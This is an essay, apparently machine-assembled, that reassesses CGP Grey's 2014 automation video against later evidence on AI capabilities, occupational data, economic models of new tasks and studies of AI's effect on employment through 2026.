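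The news-writing software was simpler still. The Associated Press began automating its reports on company earnings in July 2014, the month before the video. Its software took figures from a database, used rules to select what was notable and filled in sentences that people had drafted. The agency went from about 300 such reports a quarter to more than 3,000, most of which it had never had the staff to write. The software could only write about what was supplied as a table of numbers, whereas the language models of 2026 can draft an article on almost any subject.

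The video's background music came from Emily Howell, a program by the American composer David Cope. Cope fed it music by his earlier program, EMI, and steered it by approving or rejecting what it produced. Grey said that listeners could not tell its work from a human composer's. The best-known test used EMI. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook its imitation of Bach for real Bach. Emily Howell never became widely used, but Grey's claim now holds for newer systems that turn a written request into a finished song. In a survey of 9,000 people for the streaming service Deezer in November 2025, 97% could not tell fully AI-made tracks from human ones. Such tracks made up about a third of the music that Deezer received each day, but only about 0.5% of what people played.

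### Programs that learn from examples

Near the end of the video, Grey briefly described programs that teach themselves, which turned out to be his most important exhibit. It is hard to write rules for recognising a bee in a photograph, so a programmer instead collects many labelled pictures and lets the program guess. After each mistake, a procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to make that mistake less likely. The program is ready to use once it does well on new pictures. Grey later made a separate video about such programs, and Laughing Squid picked out his warning that even their creators do not understand them and can only guide them with tests.

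Language models work in much the same way, but learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train them further on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. The same approach has spread to machines that people used to program by hand. Grey told Hurley about a car whose new software had replaced the hand-written driving rules with a network trained on videos of people driving. He found it "spooky" how human the car's driving had become at junctions and in narrow streets.

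In 2024 neither Grey nor Hurley expected such systems to become fully reliable. Hurley had asked ChatGPT for links to old articles, and it got every address wrong by two characters. He doubted that anyone would soon solve the problem of invented facts, and concluded that wholesale replacement of workers was further off than he had feared in 2022. Grey agreed that nobody could ever be certain what such a system was doing, but paid more attention to how fast the systems were improving. He could use Claude to write small programs only because he knew a little Python, and he did not think that knowledge would be necessary for much longer.

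Grey's guess has held up better. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated 535,000 lines of code into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. AI is also doing more research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

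Hurley was right that the systems would go on making mistakes. But a program that fails a test does no harm, and the model can try again, so it can make many errors before it produces something that works. A driverless car has to get nearly everything right the first time. This difference probably explains much of why automated programming has advanced faster than driverless taxis, and it suggests that office work will be easier to automate where someone can easily check the result.

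Some of Grey's examples were the wrong products for the right functions. Watson and Emily Howell both faded, and learning software of a different kind took over. Baxter fits this pattern only in part, because other robot arms took its market but nothing had fulfilled its larger promise by the end of 2025. Google's car and the programs for discovery, trading and earnings reports don't fit it, since the car project became Waymo and the programs already worked in 2014. Crediting Grey for later machines also risks being too generous, because almost no prediction of automation could fail if any later machine could vindicate it. Grey's premise was that the substitutes had already arrived, and in 2014 that was true of a few narrow jobs.

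Grey reached a similar verdict in August 2024. He had expected to be able to order a self-driving taxi almost anywhere within ten years. He had since spent months in Phoenix, where Waymos were all around him, but had been too busy to try one. Most of them were apparently carrying tourists who were filming the empty driver's seat. Physical automation had advanced more slowly than he expected. Software had also been slower than expected for a while, but had then been "terrifyingly fast" for two years, so he would no longer dare to forecast ten years ahead.

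He still believed that whatever is faster and cheaper wins in the end, but said it takes longer than people think. He said a technology begins to spread when it becomes cheaper, and that organisations tend to keep doing what already works until new ones, built without the old parts, replace them. He knew people who still held jobs he was fairly sure Claude could do.

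## Whether new jobs would replace the lost ones

Grey's third premise is that new jobs will not absorb the people machines displace. He bases it on his list of occupations, in which the first new one comes 33rd. He says that the US census of 1776 tracked only a few kinds of job, and that there are now hundreds.

The United States held no census in 1776. The first, in 1790, recorded race, sex and whether people were free, but census takers did not ask about occupations until 1820. The mistake does not affect the rest of the argument.

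Miessler (2014), in *How Vulnerable is Our Economy to Automation?*, believed that Grey's list came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is very likely, but the Bureau runs two surveys with different totals. Its survey of employers found 4.6 million retail salespersons and 3.4 million cashiers in May 2014 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational employment and wages in 2014*, 2015). Both groups are larger than the 3 million transport workers who come first on Grey's list, so he probably used the Bureau's survey of households, which finds fewer shop workers.

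The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides occupations. It counts transport as one large entry but splits computer work into many, such as programmer, developer, systems analyst and support specialist. Computer occupations together held about 3.8 million jobs in 2014 and would have ranked near the top as a single entry. That was still less than 3% of employment, so Grey was right that occupations with new names employ few people.

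He then compares the 45% of the workforce on his list with the 25% unemployment of the Great Depression. Unemployment would reach that level only if machines took a little over half of the listed jobs and nobody who lost one found other work.

### From automatable jobs to lost jobs

*The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that Ford cited, had already found that 47% of American employment, or over 60 million jobs, was susceptible to automation within a decade or two. This figure is very similar to Grey's, but the resemblance is a coincidence, because Grey added up whole occupations, whereas Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

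Frey and Osborne first asked machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a program to relate those labels to nine features of the work, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to give every occupation a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations that scored above 70%. They said they did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take.

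People with the same job title do different tasks, which is one reason for caution. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put only 9% of jobs in rich countries at high risk when they looked at the tasks individual workers reported instead of treating each occupation as uniform. Even when a machine could do a job, an employer will replace the worker only if the machine is cheaper, and the worker may then find another job. About 41% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Someone in 1900 who correctly predicted that machines could do nearly all farm work would still have been badly wrong to forecast 40% unemployment.

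The effect would also depend on how quickly the jobs disappeared. If machines took 60 million jobs over 20 years, 250,000 people would lose their jobs each month. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a normal month, and most of them find other work. An extra 250,000 would be a serious burden but not obviously unmanageable, as long as employers kept creating jobs that people could do. If the same losses came within three years, they would add about 1.7 million a month, doubling the usual total.

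### New tasks inside old occupations

Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. *AI and the Transportation Workforce* (2025), for example, divides transport jobs into the tasks listed in a federal database and uses how often workers do each task to estimate roughly how they spend their time. Besides driving, a truck driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load and keeps records. If software drove the truck, somebody would still have to do those other tasks, though that person might not ride in the cab.

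Autor, who had disputed mass displacement in the month the video was released, later used bank tellers as his example in a talk transcribed on Amara. Cash machines let each branch manage with about a third fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number of tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and the mid-2010s, to about half a million. They handled less cash and spent more time solving customers' problems and selling loans and credit cards. Smartphones then let customers do without the branch, and by 2023 there were only about 350,000 tellers. The cash machine had complemented tellers, as the railway had complemented horses, until another technology took over their remaining work.

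A list of occupations can miss new work because the tasks change while the title stays the same. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues looked for new work in the index that census clerks use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. The Census Bureau revises this index every decade, so a title that appears in one edition but not the one before is a sign of new work. "Mental-health counselor" was added in 1970, "conference planner" in 1990 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940.

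Grey counted broad occupations, while Autor and his colleagues counted narrow specialities within them, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. The narrower count is the better measure of whether new work appears, since a nurse who runs a dialysis machine does something that no nurse did in 1914. But it may overstate the change, because some new titles are new names for old work, and the 60% is an estimate, not a count of the people who hold each title. Autor and his colleagues also found that technology that replaces tasks had reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 than before, while technology that creates new work had not raised demand any more strongly.

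Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showed how new tasks can offset automation in *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018). Suppose that production requires a range of tasks, numbered from N − 1 for the oldest to N for the newest. Machines do every task up to number I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, buyers spend equally on every task, so the share of income that goes to workers equals the share of tasks they do:

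wL/Y = N − I

The wage is w = (N − I) × Y/L, where N − I is the share of tasks people do, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. Automation raises I, which gives workers a smaller share of a larger output. If people do 60% of the tasks and machines take a tenth of those, people are left with 54%, and wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 11%. New tasks raise N, and the oldest tasks, which machines were doing, drop out of use, so the human share recovers.

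In the model, automation also makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so firms gain less by automating the next task and inventors gain more by creating new tasks for people. If this response is strong enough, automation and the creation of new tasks stay in balance.

Acemoglu and Restrepo later estimated how far new tasks had offset the effect of automation on demand for labour in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%. New tasks therefore made up for only half of the loss during the period in which Grey made the video, although demand for labour could still grow because the whole economy was growing.

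The weak point is the assumption that people start out better than machines at the newest tasks. That was reasonable when a machine needed years of engineering for each new job. If a machine can do a task as soon as the task exists, new tasks no longer raise N − I, and nothing offsets automation. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the economist Daniel Susskind takes seriously the possibility of "structural" technological unemployment, in which there is no longer enough work for everyone, even though earlier alarms about automation proved false.

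Prompt engineering may be an early example of a job that was created by AI and then automated by it, though one job proves little. In 2023, companies advertised salaries of up to $335,000 for people who could word instructions so that a language model would follow them. By April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* was calling the job obsolete, partly because the models had become better at interpreting what people meant.

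New jobs may also be worse than the old ones. A commenter on HN Theater pointed to warehouse pickers, who fetch the items a computer assigns them and have no path to promotion.

### Employment since 2014

Official figures now cover more than a decade since the video. The table lists them beside the probabilities Frey and Osborne gave in 2013. The counts for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*, but the figure for truck drivers is from 2024.

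| Occupation | Probability of automation | Jobs in 2014 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 92% | 4.6 million | 3.9 million | −15% |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.4 million | 3.1 million | −9% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 1.6 million | 2.1 million | about +27% |
| Registered nurses | 1% | 2.7 million | 3.4 million | +26% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 39% and 74% | 2.1 million | 4.3 million | about double |

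Total employment grew by about 15% over the same period, from 135 million to about 156 million. (The second figure follows from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), in which 6.4 million construction and extraction workers make up 4.1% of the total.) The share of all jobs held by salespersons and cashiers therefore fell from nearly 6% to about 4.5%. Machines account for some of this decline, but shoppers also bought more online, which shifted work from shops to warehouses and delivery vans.

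Grey expected transport jobs to be among the first to disappear, but employers have added about half a million truck drivers since the video. Care aides are now the largest occupation in the country. Looking after old or ill people is not new work, so its growth supports Grey's observation that most jobs are old kinds of job. But it counts against his conclusion, because displaced workers don't need new occupations if the old ones expand. Care aides are poorly paid, however, earning about $17 an hour in 2024.

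The American unemployment rate was 6.1% in August 2014. It was 4% in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026), although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explained that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million in a year.

The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it could miss the workers in Grey's forecast if they gave up because no employer wanted them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed and another 6.0 million wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Counting both groups gives a rate of about 7.4%, less than a third of the level in the Depression. Only 448,000 people had stopped looking because they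 believed there were no jobs for them. The share of adults with a job was 59.3%, slightly higher than in August 2014 even though the population had aged.

Pay was weaker. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November, as Rainey noted, while prices rose by 3.7%. The models of automation predict that real pay will fall when machines compete with people, but a fall in a single year has many possible causes.

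### Studies of AI and employment

Jobs can disappear in the occupations that AI affects most without a visible change in national totals. Researchers now measure an occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up, and programming, writing and customer service rank near the top. Different jobs looked most vulnerable in 2014. Gans, at Digitopoly, expected machines to take the routine work shown in the video, but thought journalism and the law were safer because machines showed no sign of doing the higher cognitive parts of those professions well.

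The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, used records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. It compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites the same research but puts the relative decline for young workers at 16%.

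Employers may have hired fewer of these workers rather than dismissing them, and part of the 13% relative decline comes from growth in other jobs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI can replace a new graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than what people learn from years of practice.

The main dispute is about the cause, because interest rates began to rise in March 2022 and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to remove such effects by comparing occupations within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole company would not affect the comparison. They also found the same result when they left out technology firms. But a company that needs to save money may cut junior programmers before junior staff in other jobs, and the comparison cannot fully rule that out.

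*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) strengthens this objection. Using unemployment insurance records, it found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. LinkedIn profiles showed that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering those occupations less often than earlier graduates had. ChatGPT cannot have started that decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

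Bharat Chandar, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations when he used the government's household survey instead. The two results are compatible because the survey covers about 60,000 households a month, and few include a 23-year-old programmer. It can therefore rule out a large general effect much better than a loss confined to young people in certain jobs.

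A Danish study is a more direct test because the researchers could see who used chatbots. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 2%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time. About 8% of workers had acquired new tasks because of AI, such as teachers who now check whether pupils wrote their own homework. These are new tasks of the kind in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, although checking homework in this way gives the school nothing it did not have before.

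Freelancers were affected sooner, since a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online labour platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found a similar split across sectors. Employment rose on average where exposure to AI was high, but fell where AI replaced people most directly.

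AI has therefore probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though how much harder is uncertain. There is no good evidence yet that it has reduced employment overall. Most of these studies use data from 2025 or earlier, before AI was writing most of the code at companies such as Anthropic. In October 2026 there was still no sign of a collapse in office work. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year, and unemployment among graduates was 2.6%. But that rate covers only people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most of the group in which Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found the decline.

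### If machines could do all the work

Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models the extreme case, an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work. It separates the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or making scientific discoveries, from supplementary work that the economy could grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, because it would otherwise hold back the rest of the economy. People may still do some of the supplementary work, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

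People can still earn wages in Restrepo's model, but a wage can be no higher than the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. If a computer that rents for $2 can do what a person does in an hour, nobody will pay that person $20 for it. Output eventually grows in step with computing power, and the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero. Workers need not become poorer than they are now, because their wages can hold steady or rise while the rest of the economy grows much faster. But any improvement that lets the same computer replace more workers lowers wages, and nothing in the model keeps them above living expenses, so many people could earn too little to live on even if everyone had a job.

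*In the AI Economy, There Will Be Zero Percent Unemployment*, by the AI developer Andrew Mayne, argues that faster growth will create more jobs than technology destroys, partly because customers will still prefer people for some services. Restrepo's limit on wages does not apply when customers are paying for a person, because no amount of computing power can supply one. In chess, for example, computers have beaten the best players since 1997, but people still pay to watch and learn from other people.

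People do prefer humans for some work, but it is hard to know how many jobs that preference could support. Few people make a living from chess. Care, teaching and hospitality employ far more, but customers there may accept a machine if it costs a tenth as much. They would also need an income to pay for human workers.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the limit is near. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a conference of AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. An invention has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which is slow. He expects jobs to become radically different and urges people to develop judgement, taste and skills that complement AI.

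Narayanan presents this partly as a bet. Some people in Silicon Valley are trying to get rich quickly before their skills become worthless. If AI turns out to amplify people instead of replacing them, he says, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. But someone who spends those years learning will have little to live on if AI does replace people. Narayanan also makes an exception for a sharp break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but says he is not very worried about it.

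People who already have a career can follow his advice most easily. Workers usually develop judgement by doing the simpler parts of a job for years, and if employers give those parts to machines, people starting their careers will need another way to learn it.
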